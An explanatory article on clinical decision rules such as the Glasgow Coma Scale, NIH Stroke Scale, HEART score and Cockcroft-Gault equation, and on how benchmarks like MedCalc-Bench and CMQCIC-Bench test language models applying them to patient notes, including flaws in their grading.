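# Testing large language models on clinical scores and decision rules applied to patient notes

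## Clinical scores, patient notes and language models

Doctors and nurses record much of what they know about a patient as free text in admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Hospitals also need numbers and yes-or-no judgments from the same observations, to decide who gets a brain scan or what dose of a drug is safe, and to measure how often a ward meets a standard of care. A clinical decision rule is an explicit published procedure that turns findings about a patient into a score, a class or a recommended action. Clinicians apply such rules from memory, on paper forms or with online calculators. Researchers now test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can apply these rules to patient notes.

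Two neurological scales show most of what makes the job hard.

### The Glasgow Coma Scale

Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett, neurosurgeons at the University of Glasgow, introduced the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) in 1974 to describe how far a patient's consciousness is impaired. The examiner looks at eye opening, speech and movement, and records the best response in each. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, lists these levels:

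| Points | Eye opening | Verbal response | Motor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Obeys commands |
| 5 | – | Oriented | Localises pain |
| 4 | Spontaneous | Confused | Withdraws from pain |
| 3 | To sound | Inappropriate words | Abnormal flexion to pain |
| 2 | To pain | Incomprehensible sounds | Abnormal extension to pain |
| 1 | None | None | None |

The total is the sum of the three, so it runs from 3 (no response of any kind) to 15 (normal).

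An invented examination note reads, "Eyes open only to nail-bed pressure, moans, no words, pulls the hand away." On the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), opening the eyes to a painful stimulus scores 2 points, moaning without words scores 2, and pulling away scores 4. The total is 8, which clinicians write as GCS 8 = E2 V2 M4.

The motor score of 4 depends on one verb. If the patient's other hand had come across the midline of the body, the movement would count as localising by the criterion in StatPearls, and the total would be 9. On the usual classification of head injury (3 to 8 severe, 9 to 12 moderate, 13 to 15 mild), that would move the patient from severe to moderate. Sources differ slightly on the classification. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the scale's own website put moderate injury at 9 to 12 and severe injury below 8, which leaves a patient with exactly 8 unclassified. The Merck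 Manuals' *Glasgow Coma Scale* likewise puts coma at scores below 8.

Notes from different periods and schools may also use different versions of the scale. According to the website's *GCS Aid*, the original motor scale had five steps, and a sixth was added in 1976 to separate normal from abnormal flexion, but the shorter version stayed in use. A fully alert patient totals 14 with the five-step motor scale. Eye opening "to pain" is now called "to pressure" and still scores 2.

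The three components have four, five and six levels, which make 120 combinations but only 13 totals, so many different combinations share a total. The *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore advise clinicians to describe all three responses and never the total alone. Guidelines nevertheless use the total in decisions about head scans, hospital admission, intubation (placing a breathing tube) and surgery.

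### The NIH Stroke Scale

The NIH Stroke Scale (NIHSS) measures how severe a stroke is. The official form, *NIH Stroke Scale* (2024), from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), has 11 numbered items, from alertness and eye movements to speech and neglect of one side of the body. Some items have parts, and the examiner marks each arm and leg separately, giving 15 marks in all. Each mark ranges from 0 (normal) to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4, and the maximums add up to 42.

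A patient whose right arm drifts down without reaching the bed gets 1 point. A slightly uneven smile adds 1, and slurred but understandable speech adds another. If everything else is normal, the total is 3.

A rise in score, such as from 8 to 12, means that a patient is improving on the GCS but getting worse on the NIHSS. A healthy person scores 15 on the GCS and 0 on the NIHSS.

Many of the points depend on conventions that are not obvious from the item names. A patient in a coma automatically gets 2 for sensation and 3 for language. Limb ataxia, a clumsiness that points to damage in the cerebellum, counts as absent in a patient who is paralysed, so a more disabled patient can get fewer points on that item. When asked the month and their own age, a patient who cannot answer because of a breathing tube gets 1, and one who does not understand the questions because of aphasia, the loss of language,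 gets 2. NINDS also tells examiners to score what the patient does, not what they think the patient could do. Someone scoring from a note hours later depends on its author having recorded enough of this detail, and even at the bedside two examiners can disagree.

### Three kinds of rule

The GCS and the NIHSS are additive scores, which sum the points given for each finding. So is the HEART score, which emergency departments use for chest pain. HEART stands for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Each element gets 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total of 0 to 10. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports that the score's developers chose the five elements by expert opinion, not statistical regression. The score still separates patients well by risk. Martins, Amado and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Performance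 of the HEART Score for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, cite a multicentre validation in which about 1% of patients with 0 to 3 points had a major cardiac event, against 12% with 4 to 6 points and 65% with 7 to 10. *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* explains that emergency departments treat a total of 3 or less as safe for discharge.

Other rules are equations. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEDCALC-BENCH*, a test of medical calculation for language models, separate the two on the ground that an equation puts a patient's values into a formula instead of adding up points. The Cockcroft-Gault equation is a common example. It estimates creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys remove the waste product creatinine from the blood:

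creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

For women the result is multiplied by 0.85. Doctors use it to set the dose of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys.

Logical criteria give neither points nor a measurement but a yes or a no. Quality indicators, which measure care across a whole hospital, usually work this way. One indicator in Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CMQCIC-Bench*, a Chinese set of test questions, is the share of patients with bleeding inside the brain who leave hospital no worse than they arrived. For a patient with two GCS scores the criterion is

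GCS at discharge ≥ GCS at admission

and for a patient with two NIHSS scores the sign turns round:

NIHSS at discharge ≤ NIHSS at admission.

The hospital's figure is the number of patients who meet the criterion divided by the number with the diagnosis. The logic is trivial, but it is hard to know whether a higher score is better or worse on each scale and to find the two scores, which are often in different documents.

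### Five steps from note to result

Khandekar and colleagues name three abilities that a medical calculation requires: knowing the rule, extracting the patient's values from the note, and doing the arithmetic. Dividing the work further gives five steps, which apply to scores, equations and logical criteria.

1. Choose the rule, in the right version and for the right purpose. The anticoagulant (blood thinner) apixaban shows why the purpose matters. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, explain that in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, doctors halve the dose for a patient who meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. When the same drug treats a clot in a vein or the lungs, none of the three applies.

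2. Find the facts. A long note may contain four creatinine values and two weights. NHS North East London's *Calculating renal function (creatinine clearance) when monitoring Direct Oral Anticoagulants (DOACs)* (2024) specifies which to take: the patient's actual body weight, from within the last year, and a blood result from within the last month. The same fact can also go by several names, such as HbA1c and glycohemoglobin for one blood test.

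3. Map the facts to the rule's categories. A note may give a blood pressure of 160/100 and never use the word "hypertension", though hypertension is what the rule counts. A note that does not mention diabetes is harder, since the patient may not have it or nobody may have asked.

4. Combine the results by adding the points, working out the formula or applying the logic.

5. State the result, or say that the record does not allow one.

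Mapping depends on the exact wording of a rule. Khandekar and colleagues describe the age element of the HEART score as two points for patients older than 65, one point between 45 and 64, and zero otherwise. Read literally, that gives a patient of exactly 65 no points, whereas the usual score card gives two. If that patient has one point for history, one for risk factors and none for the other elements, the literal reading leads to a total of 2 and a discharge, while the score card leads to a total of 4 and a place in the intermediate group. The points for troponin also depend on which version of the score is used. In the version for newer, high-sensitivity tests that Martins and colleagues used, any value above the upper reference limit scores 2 points, whereas in the older version a value of one to three times the limit scores only 1.

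The last step also needs its own rule. Suppose a patient with a breathing tube opens their eyes to sound (3) and localises pain (5) but cannot speak. Entering 1 for speech gives a GCS of 9 and makes the patient look sicker than the findings justify. Under the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the clinician should instead write "NT" (not testable) and report no total. StatPearls agrees, but also describes a notation that adds a T to an intubated patient's score and a method of estimating speech from the other two components. Here the estimate would add 4 points and give 12. So 9 is wrong, and whether 12 is acceptable depends on the convention in use. Declining to give a total because the record does not settle it is an example of what researchers call abstention.

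### How an early slip reaches the prescription

A man of 78 with atrial fibrillation weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. His doctor wants to prescribe rivaroxaban, another anticoagulant. The standard dose is 20 mg a day, and the European label lowers it to 15 mg when creatinine clearance is between 15 and 49 mL/min. Cockcroft-Gault gives

(140 − 78) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.2) = 43 mL/min,

so he should get 15 mg.

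Laboratories, however, usually report the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which also describes how well the kidneys filter but comes from a different equation. For this man, the 2021 version of the common CKD-EPI equation gives about 62. Anyone who compares 62 with the threshold of 49 prescribes 20 mg, a third more than the label allows. The patient's facts, the arithmetic and the comparison with the threshold are all correct, but the choice of equation is wrong.

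Sorce and colleagues report that eGFR and Cockcroft-Gault lead to different doses in 4 to 34% of patients, depending on the drug. *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), describes a report of a suspected adverse reaction in which the prescriber had based an elderly patient's first anticoagulant dose on eGFR. NHS Scotland's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment* calls for Cockcroft-Gault when adjusting doses for anyone aged 75 or over. Sorce and colleagues stress that Cockcroft-Gault remains the reference because the trials behind the dosing rules used it, and that it is not the better measure of kidney function. A model that used general medical knowledge to choose the more accurate equation would get the dose wrong.

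A mistake in finding the facts can also lead to a prescription of 20 mg. For example, with an out-of-date weight of 75 kg, Cockcroft-Gault gives 54 mL/min, which results in that dose. A grader who sees only "20 mg" cannot tell which mistake produced it.

### Language models, benchmarks and examinations

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next words. Further training makes it follow instructions, so a user can paste in a note, ask for the NIHSS and get an answer in ordinary prose. Unless someone connects a calculator or supplies the rule, the model must rely on its training for both the scoring table and the arithmetic.

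A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a marking method, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Here a typical item has a patient note, a question such as "What is this patient's HEART score?" and a reference answer. The simplest measure is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the reference answer, whatever steps led to it.

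Language models do very well on medical examination questions, but Khandekar and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they can also fill in a score sheet. First, well-known medical question sets such as MedQA, which draws on professional licensing examinations, mostly test knowledge and verbal reasoning, with little calculation. Second, the questions are multiple choice, and a clinician with a patient has no list of options. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, and a capable reader can often eliminate two or three, whereas the NIHSS has 43 possible totals.

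Examination cases are also short, averaging less than a third of the length of published case reports in the collection of notes that Khandekar and colleagues assembled, and their writers have already chosen the facts that matter. An examination question may state that a patient has a GCS of 7 and ask what to do next. The candidate needs to know what a 7 means but never has to work it out from a description of the patient. Tests of school mathematics don't make up for this, because they cover the arithmetic without the medicine.

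## Turning a clinical indicator into a checkable question

A quality indicator describes a hospital, so it has to be broken down into questions about single patients before it can be used to test a model. Cleveland Clinic's *Neurological Institute Outcomes* gives a figure of 96.9% for 2023, meaning that 281 of 290 patients with ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) had a first NIHSS score before any treatment to reopen the artery or within 12 hours of reaching the emergency department. That percentage summarises 290 yes-or-no judgments, each about one patient's record. A benchmark can use judgments like these as questions if somebody has settled the right answer to each.

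Yu and colleagues split the calculation of an indicator into three steps: collect the records of all patients who belong in the denominator, pick out those who meet the numerator's criterion, and divide the second count by the first. They argue that the first step can be done with diagnosis codes and that the last is simple arithmetic, so their benchmark, CMQCIC-Bench, tests only the second step. MedCalc-Bench, by Khandekar and colleagues, has no denominators, because each question is about one patient's score or measurement.

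### The general form

The questions in both benchmarks have the same structure:

answer = R(f₁(note), f₂(note), ..., fₖ(note))

Each f extracts one clinical fact from the note and returns a number, a category or a yes or no. R is the rule that turns the k facts into an answer. The GCS uses three facts, and R adds them up. The apixaban dose also uses three, and R checks whether at least two meet their thresholds.

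R is mechanical and takes only a few lines of code. Most of the medical judgment is in the f's, such as deciding that "moans, no words" is a verbal response of 2. If the note lacks a fact, its f can return nothing, so R must specify how to handle that case.

The number of facts a question needs matters because mistakes accumulate. CMQCIC-Bench questions need between 1 and 13 facts, with an average of 3.6. MedCalc-Bench questions need between 1 and 31, with an average of 5.4. The maximum of 31 is for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots in the veins. Suppose a model reads each fact correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would then get every fact right for 81% of questions that need 4 facts, 51% of those that need 13 and 20% of those that need 31. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are not independent and a wrong fact does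 not always change the answer.

### From 76 indicators to 785 questions

Yu and colleagues took 76 indicators covering 30 diseases from official Chinese documents, choosing ones they considered challenging. The notes come from iiyi.com, a Chinese medical website where doctors share cases. For each indicator, they used diagnosis codes and diagnostic findings to select patients who belong in the denominator. They also removed the names of patients and hospitals.

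Every patient is thus meant to be eligible for the indicator in the question, so the questions never test whether a model can detect that an indicator does not apply. In a hospital, checking whether an indicator applies can take some reading. For example, China's official indicators for brain injury care, gov.cn's *脑损伤评价医疗质量控制指标（2024 年版）* (2024), define a spontaneous brain haemorrhage as one not caused by an injury, an aneurysm, a malformed vessel, a tumour or surgery.

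The rules are often too compressed to check against a note, so the next step was to rewrite them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted the new versions, and human experts reviewed them. GPT-4o first added background knowledge, such as the range of each scale and which end is healthy. It then broke each rule into simpler ones, written both in words and in symbols. Finally, it turned the facts these rules need into fill-in-the-blank templates, such as "admission GCS score is _".

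One of the indicators is about opening a narrowed heart artery. The procedure counts as a success if the remaining narrowing is under 20% after a stent, or under 50% after a balloon alone, and if blood flow reaches grade 3 on the TIMI scale, the highest grade. As a formula, this is

[(stent and narrowing < 20%) or (balloon alone and narrowing < 50%)] and TIMI = 3.

In one patient's note, the doctor found no significant narrowing after the stent and a TIMI grade of 2. The correct answer is False. To reach that answer, a model has to interpret "no significant narrowing" as less than 20% narrowing and still check the last condition.

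GPT-4o also drafted the reference answers. It copied the relevant passages from each note, determined each fact, applied the rule in a written explanation and answered True or False. Annotators guided by medical experts then checked whether the facts and logic were correct and matched the note, and they removed poor cases. This left 785 questions, each with its note, explanation and answer.

Yu and colleagues built a second, private set in the same way from the records of leading Chinese hospitals, with 314 questions on 42 indicators. Its notes average 521 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 380 in the public set. The public notes are shorter because they are already summaries that give, for instance, only the key laboratory results, so a model has less to search through than it would in a hospital's own notes.

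GPT-4o is also one of the 20 models tested. Reviewers who see a finished draft with a plausible explanation will catch clear mistakes, but they may accept a debatable reading of the note. GPT-4o would then earn a point for repeating its earlier reading. Having experts answer some of the questions without seeing the draft could have shown how often this happens.

### The haemorrhage indicator, case by case

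The indicator that the previous section introduced, on patients with bleeding inside the brain, has the full name "ICH Improvement/Stabilization at Discharge Rate". ICH stands for intracerebral haemorrhage. Yu and colleagues define it as the proportion of ICH patients "with discharge GCS/NIHSS better than admission score". It needs four facts, and the symbolic version of the rule joins the two comparisons from the previous section with an "or":

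(discharge GCS ≥ admission GCS) or (discharge NIHSS ≤ admission NIHSS) → True.

Patient A has a GCS of 12 and an NIHSS of 14 on admission, and a GCS of 14 and an NIHSS of 9 at discharge. Since 14 ≥ 12 and 9 ≤ 14, both conditions of the rule hold, and the answer is true under any reasonable reading of the indicator.

In patient B the two scales disagree. The GCS falls from 14 to 13 while the NIHSS improves from 9 to 6, as might happen if strength returns to an arm but the patient has become confused. The first half of the rule is false and the second is true, so the "or" makes the answer True, and the hospital gets credit for a patient who is less conscious than on arrival. The definition alone is ambiguous, because the slash in "GCS/NIHSS" could also mean that both scores must improve, which would make the answer False. Yu and colleagues write "or" in their calculation formula, so True is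 correct for this benchmark.

Patient C has a GCS of 13 and an NIHSS of 6 on both days. The word "Stabilization" in the indicator's name, the ≥ sign and the phrase "better or equal" in a figure caption all point to True. But the definition has "better than", and the version of the rule in words has "larger than", which point to False. True makes more sense, because a patient who arrives with a perfect 15 and 0 cannot improve and, on the strict reading, would always count against the hospital. Still, a model that has only the definition must work this out for itself, and a literal reader gets the question wrong. (The benchmark is in Chinese, so some of the mismatch may come from the English translation.)

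Because of the ≥ sign, a patient who arrives in the deepest coma, with a GCS of 3, and leaves with the same score oddly counts as stable. The definition also has no rule for patients who die in hospital.

Suppose that nobody recorded an NIHSS at discharge for patients D and E. Patient D is otherwise like patient A. The GCS rose from 12 to 14, so one half of the "or" is true, and the answer is True whatever the missing score was. Patient E is otherwise like patient B. The GCS fell from 14 to 13, so the answer depends on the missing score. It would be True if the NIHSS was 6 and False if it was 12.

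Patient E's record does not settle the question, but the format allows only True or False. In Yu and colleagues' worked example, both NIHSS scores are missing, and the result for that half of the rule is "not sure, False", so unknown counts as false. This doesn't change the answer in their example, because the GCS has risen and the answer is True anyway. For patient E, the same convention means that missing data counts as a finding that the patient got worse.

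Each reading gives a different pattern of answers:

| Patient | GCS | NIHSS | Either score no worse | Either score strictly better | Both scores no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 → 14 | 14 → 9 | True | True | True |
| B | 14 → 13 | 9 → 6 | True | True | False |
| C | 13 → 13 | 6 → 6 | True | False | True |
| D | 12 → 14 | 14 → missing | True | True | Undetermined |
| E | 14 → 13 | 9 → missing | Undetermined | Undetermined | False |

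The treatment of missing scores also changes the hospital's figure. The denominator is all ICH patients, including those without scores. Suppose that out of 100 such patients, 60 leave no worse, 20 leave worse and 20 have no discharge scores. The rate is 60% if missing counts as false and 75% if the hospital leaves those 20 out. The true rate could be anything from 60 to 80%. A hospital could therefore raise its rate by recording more scores, without treating anyone better. China's official brain injury indicators include a separate measure of assessment, the share of patients with a spontaneous haemorrhage who had a GCS assessment. An explanatory note requires one assessment at admission and one before discharge.

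### From 55 calculators to 1,047 questions

Khandekar and colleagues chose 55 calculators listed as popular on MDCalc, a medical calculator website that many clinicians use. Of these, 19 are additive scores and 36 are equations. The team aimed for up to 20 patient notes per calculator.

Most of the notes come from a collection of about 180,000 that the researchers compiled from public sources. About 167,000 are summaries of patients in published case reports, and almost 13,000 are cases from medical examination questions. To match notes to calculators, GPT-3.5 first searched every note for 32 common facts, such as weight, creatinine and GCS. It then judged whether the calculator was suitable for each shortlisted patient. GPT-4 extracted the remaining facts, and the researchers kept a note only if it had every number the calculator needs and at least half of all the facts. Medical professionals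 then checked and corrected the extracted values.

Khandekar and colleagues print a sample from the first search that shows why the checking was necessary. The note describes a 23-year-old man with a viral infection of the liver. GPT-3.5 listed his systolic blood pressure as 110, but the note gives no blood pressure, and 110 is his pulse rate. It also listed his bilirubin, a substance in the blood, as 0.34 centimetres, which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall.

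The eligibility check accepted some odd matches between patients and indicators. One question is how many criteria of the PERC rule a 61-year-old man meets. Doctors use this rule to identify patients who are so unlikely to have a clot in the lungs that they need no tests. The question still has a correct answer, but a doctor would not need it because, according to the note, a scan has already found clots in both of the man's lungs.

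The search found no suitable notes for 21 of the calculators, so the researchers had to create them. The paper's main text lists 10 calculators with computer-generated notes and 11 with notes written by clinicians, but the appendix reverses these numbers. At 20 notes each, these calculators account for about 420 of the 1,047 questions, or two in five.

The computer-generated notes are single sentences with random but plausible values, such as a list of three painkillers and their doses. Notes for the three date calculators average 25 words, compared with 891 for the laboratory equations. The computer-generated notes test whether a model knows the formula and can do the arithmetic, but they contain almost nothing to search through.

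Clinicians wrote the notes for some of the scores, including the GCS. They started from a spreadsheet that gave a value for each fact and invented a patient to fit. The instructions told them to avoid the rule's own words and to describe, for example, tiredness and raised liver enzymes instead of "mild liver disease". They also had to add irrelevant findings, and they could leave out some of the yes-or-no facts. These instructions make the mapping step harder than in a note that names every category. Starting from the spreadsheet also guarantees that the note includes facts such as how the patient responded to pain, which a busy doctor may never write down.

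Writing the note from the spreadsheet has its own risk, since descriptive details can contradict the spreadsheet. In the sample that came with the instructions, the spreadsheet lists signs of deep vein thrombosis as absent, but the note describes a swollen, tender and warm calf.

A computer script then calculated each reference answer and wrote out the steps. One example uses the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates how urgently a patient with bleeding in the upper gut needs treatment. The patient is a woman with a haemoglobin of 13 g/dL (0 points), a blood urea nitrogen of 34 mg/dL (4), a systolic blood pressure of 90 (2), a pulse of 80 (0), black stools (1) and heart failure (2). She has not fainted and has no liver disease, so the total is 9.

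A script does not make arithmetic mistakes, which is a clear advantage over an answer that a language model drafts. But a gap in the script affects every patient who falls into it. In the printed code for this score, a man gets 1 point for a haemoglobin above 12 and up to 13, and 3 points for one from 10 to just under 12, so a man with exactly 12 gets no points.

Each question also names its calculator, so the model does not have to choose one. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) uses vaguer requests that leave the choice to the model. Even GPT-5, among the best of the 23 models tested, had difficulty picking the right calculator.

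### Right answers from wrong facts

A True-or-False question is easy to grade, but a coin gets half of them right. If a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2, so s = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 90% on True/False questions would mean that the model knew 80% of the answers, if it guessed the rest and got half of those right. Guessing also gets easier if one answer is more common. If 70% of the reference answers were True, a program that always printed "True" would score 70%.

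Besides correct guesses, the format gives credit for answers based on wrong facts. With a GCS of 12 at admission, any discharge score from 12 to 15 makes the haemorrhage rule true, so a model that misreads a discharge score of 14 as 13 still answers correctly. The paper's sample item may be an example. The excerpt from the admission record gives a GCS of 4, but the explanation starts from 13. The excerpt is abridged, so the 13 may come from a passage that was cut. The discharge score is 15, so the answer is True either way.

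The "or" in the rule can also hide a mistake about the direction of a scale. A model that treats a higher NIHSS as better would wrongly count patient A's NIHSS as worse, but it would still correctly answer True because the GCS improved. For patient B, the same model would count both scores as worse and answer False, when the correct answer is True. A benchmark meant to test whether models read each scale in the right direction therefore needs many patients like B, and how many it has depends on which notes were available.

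A number is much harder to guess. For the additive scores in MedCalc-Bench, a model's total must match the reference answer exactly. A model can still get the right total if its mistakes cancel out, for example by giving one point too many for history in the HEART score and one too few for troponin. Exact matching also treats all wrong totals alike. If the correct HEART score is 3, a 4 is marked as wrong as a 10, although the 4 might lead to an unnecessary hospital stay and the 10 to emergency treatment.

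Khandekar and colleagues accept any answer within 5% of the reference for equations, except those that give a date or the length of a pregnancy. This margin allows for rounding but is far wider than rounding requires. The 78-year-old man in the rivaroxaban example has a creatinine clearance of 43 mL/min, so any answer from 40.9 to 45.2 would pass. A model that misread his age as 75 would get 45.1 and be marked correct.

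The tolerance can even hide the use of the wrong equation. Five of the 55 calculators correct the QT interval, a measurement on the electrocardiogram, for the patient's heart rate. With RR as the time between two heartbeats in seconds, two of the formulas are

Bazett: QT ÷ RR^(1/2)

Fridericia: QT ÷ RR^(1/3)

For a QT of 400 milliseconds and a pulse of 70, the Bazett formula gives 432 and the Fridericia formula gives 421, a difference of 2.5%. If the question requires Bazett and the model uses Fridericia, the grader still marks the answer correct. The two results differ by a factor of RR^(1/6), which stays within 5% for any pulse between about 45 and 81 beats a minute, a range that includes most people at rest. At a pulse of 100, the results are 516 and 474, and the grader marks the answer wrong.

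Near a treatment threshold, an answer within the allowed error can still lead to the wrong treatment. If a patient's creatinine clearance is 48 mL/min, an answer of 50 is within 5%, but rivaroxaban is given at the reduced dose at 48 and at the full dose at 50. To catch this error, a grader would check whether the answer falls on the same side of the threshold as the correct value.

Marking the steps as well as the result would catch most of these cases. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) criticise current benchmark practice and propose a method that also evaluates the reasoning. Both benchmarks already include what this requires, because each question comes with a list of facts and a worked explanation.

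### Which score, and from when

"Admission score" is ambiguous when a patient's score changes during the first day. Suppose a patient with a brain haemorrhage reaches the hospital with a GCS of 14, which drops to 9 overnight as the bleeding grows. Surgeons operate, and three weeks later the patient goes home with a GCS of 12. No one has recorded an NIHSS. Both earlier scores are from the first day of the stay, and the answer to whether the patient improved is False if the admission score is 14 but True if it is 9. The same problem arises when a patient arrives under sedation, since the first score may reflect the drugs more than the bleeding.

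MedCalc-Bench has this problem more often, because many of its notes are case reports that follow a patient for weeks. The man with the liver infection came to the emergency department three times. His AST, a liver enzyme measured in blood, was 171 units per litre on the second visit and 692 on the third. GPT-3.5's list combines a pulse and temperature from the first visit, the AST from the second and a platelet count from the third, so an equation using these values would not describe his condition on any single day.

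Khandekar and colleagues had a rule for such cases but describe it in two ways. The printed instructions to the models call for the value from when the note was written and exclude values after treatment. In their limitations, they describe the instruction as calling for the value on the first day of admission, and they acknowledge that this day is sometimes hard to identify when a note covers several visits. In a case report, the first day of admission and the time of writing can be far apart. A model has even less guidance if the question is only what the patient's score is, with no time specified. It may calculate a correct score for the wrong day, which the grader will count as a mistake.

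Hospital indicators often specify when a score must be recorded or a treatment given. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, defines the date of the initial ICH score, a measure of how severe a brain haemorrhage is, as the date when staff first performed it "at this hospital". That rules out a score from the ambulance or from another hospital. The Cleveland Clinic figure has its limit of 12 hours. One of the official Chinese indicators, on lowering blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, is stricter. Treatment must start within two hours of the bleeding, systolic pressure must fall to 140 within an hour of treatment, and it must then stay between 130 and 150 for the rest of the hospital stay. The indicator also defines a mild to moderate haemorrhage as one with a GCS of 5 or more. Checking this indicator takes more facts than checking the improvement indicator, but two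 careful readers of the same record should reach the same answer.

### When the note does not settle the question

MedCalc-Bench also has no "cannot be determined" option. It includes only notes with every necessary number, so no equation should lack a value such as creatinine or weight. Yes-or-no facts can still be absent, because up to half of all the facts may be missing. If a note does not mention liver disease, for example, the script assumes that the patient has none and adds no points.

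This assumption is defensible because doctors usually write down the diseases a patient has, not the hundreds they don't have, and a clinician filling in a score sheet would often assume the same. But when every item in a score adds points, it makes the reference answer the lowest total that fits the note. If the documented items add up to 3 points and the note doesn't mention two other conditions worth 1 point each, the true total could be 3, 4 or 5. A model that answers "3 to 5, depending on whether the patient has diabetes or high blood pressure" gets no credit, even though its answer reflects the note better than "3" does.

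Treating missing facts as absent is also less safe with the PERC rule. A doctor can rule out a clot without further tests only if the patient meets none of the criteria, so each fact wrongly assumed absent makes the patient more likely to go home untested. In practice the doctor would ask the patient about anything missing, but a model working from a fixed note cannot, and under these marking rules it gets no credit for saying that someone should.

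Both benchmarks reward over-commitment, which means giving a definite answer when the model should abstain. For patient E, a model that wrote "the discharge NIHSS is missing" would get no point, while one that guessed False would get one. Adding a third answer would fix this, and some later tests allow four verdicts. With three answers, a blind guess would also be right only a third of the time.

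With these changes, the haemorrhage question might read: "Compare the first GCS and NIHSS recorded at this hospital, before any sedation or surgery, with the last ones recorded before discharge. Answer True if at least one score is the same or better, False if both are worse, and Undetermined if a missing score could change the answer. Count a patient who died in hospital as False." This version is several times the length of the original and includes decisions that the people who run the indicator should make, such as whether one better score is enough when the other is worse.

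## Benchmarks that supply the note: final answers and graded steps

MedCalc-Bench and CMQCIC-Bench both give the model a note that contains the patient data it needs, so wrong answers come from errors in reading, knowledge or arithmetic, not from a failed search. Scores have risen a lot since 2024, but they vary widely with the prompt. Graders who check the steps as well as the final answer find many right answers that were reached with wrong facts or formulas.

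### MedCalc-Bench in 2024

Khandekar and colleagues tested eight models with three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model gave only its answer. The second used chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The third added one worked example for the same calculator, with a note, a question and a full solution. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best or joint best model each time. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

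| Type of question | Average number of facts | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 2.0 | 34.6 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Laboratory equations | 3.6 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 51.7 |
| Dates | 2.0 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Drug doses | 4.0 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Risk scores | 11.5 | 14.6 | 27.5 | 33.8 |
| Severity scores | 7.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
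| Diagnostic scores | 5.3 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 53.3 |
| All questions | 5.4 | 20.8 | 37.9 | 50.9 |

The more useful kind of help depended on the type of question. For physical measurements, such as the corrected QT interval, writing out the reasoning doubled GPT-4's accuracy, and the example added only 6 percentage points. Khandekar and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned these formulas but needed to write out its reasoning to apply them. For diagnostic scores, the reasoning added 8 percentage points and the example added 25, because the example showed how the score assigns points. A worked example therefore supplies part of the rule as well as the format.

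The last three types in the table are the additive scores. Given an example, GPT-4 got 36% of these right overall, compared with 60% of the equations. The gap exists partly because scores are marked more strictly and require more facts.

Models with extra medical training did badly. PMC-LLaMA got no questions right without an example. Meditron, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), got 6% right when it gave only an answer. Its developers had not trained it to follow instructions, and it reached 26% when given an example to imitate.

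These figures are now history. They also come from the original version of the benchmark, in which later audits found many wrong reference answers.

### Newer models with plain prompts

Most newer results use a corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, with 1,100 questions. One source of these results is MedHELM, a suite of medical tests from Stanford University, described in Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) gives the best result on the MedHELM leaderboard as 34.8%, for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are reasoning models from 2025, yet they scored lower than GPT-4 did with chain-of-thought prompting on the original questions.

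In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests. The models averaged 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench without a calculator, compared with 78.4% on the licensing examination questions of MedQA. The gap between examination knowledge and filling in a score sheet has therefore persisted since GPT-4.

The two suites' results are inconsistent. The 61 models in one suite average 9 points above the best score in the other on the same task, even though many of the 61 are small. The set-ups must differ in some way that affects scores. The prompt is a likely cause, given how much GPT-4's score improved when it wrote out its reasoning. Another likely cause is how the grading program reads answers. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer, and that a simple grading program could then mark a correct choice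 as wrong.

Krohn-Grimberghe's own tests show another way a plain score can mislead. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got 36.0% on a sample of 275 questions, while its predecessor, GLM-4.6V, got 51.9% on all 1,100. Both had access to a programming environment, though nobody had told them to use it, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model used it for the arithmetic.

Scores are higher when the prompt includes one worked example. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts on a recent version of the corrected questions, and their best result was 62.7%.

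| Source | Prompt | Models | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandekar and colleagues | One example | GPT-4, original questions | 50.9% |
| MedHELM leaderboard | No example | Best result | 34.8% |
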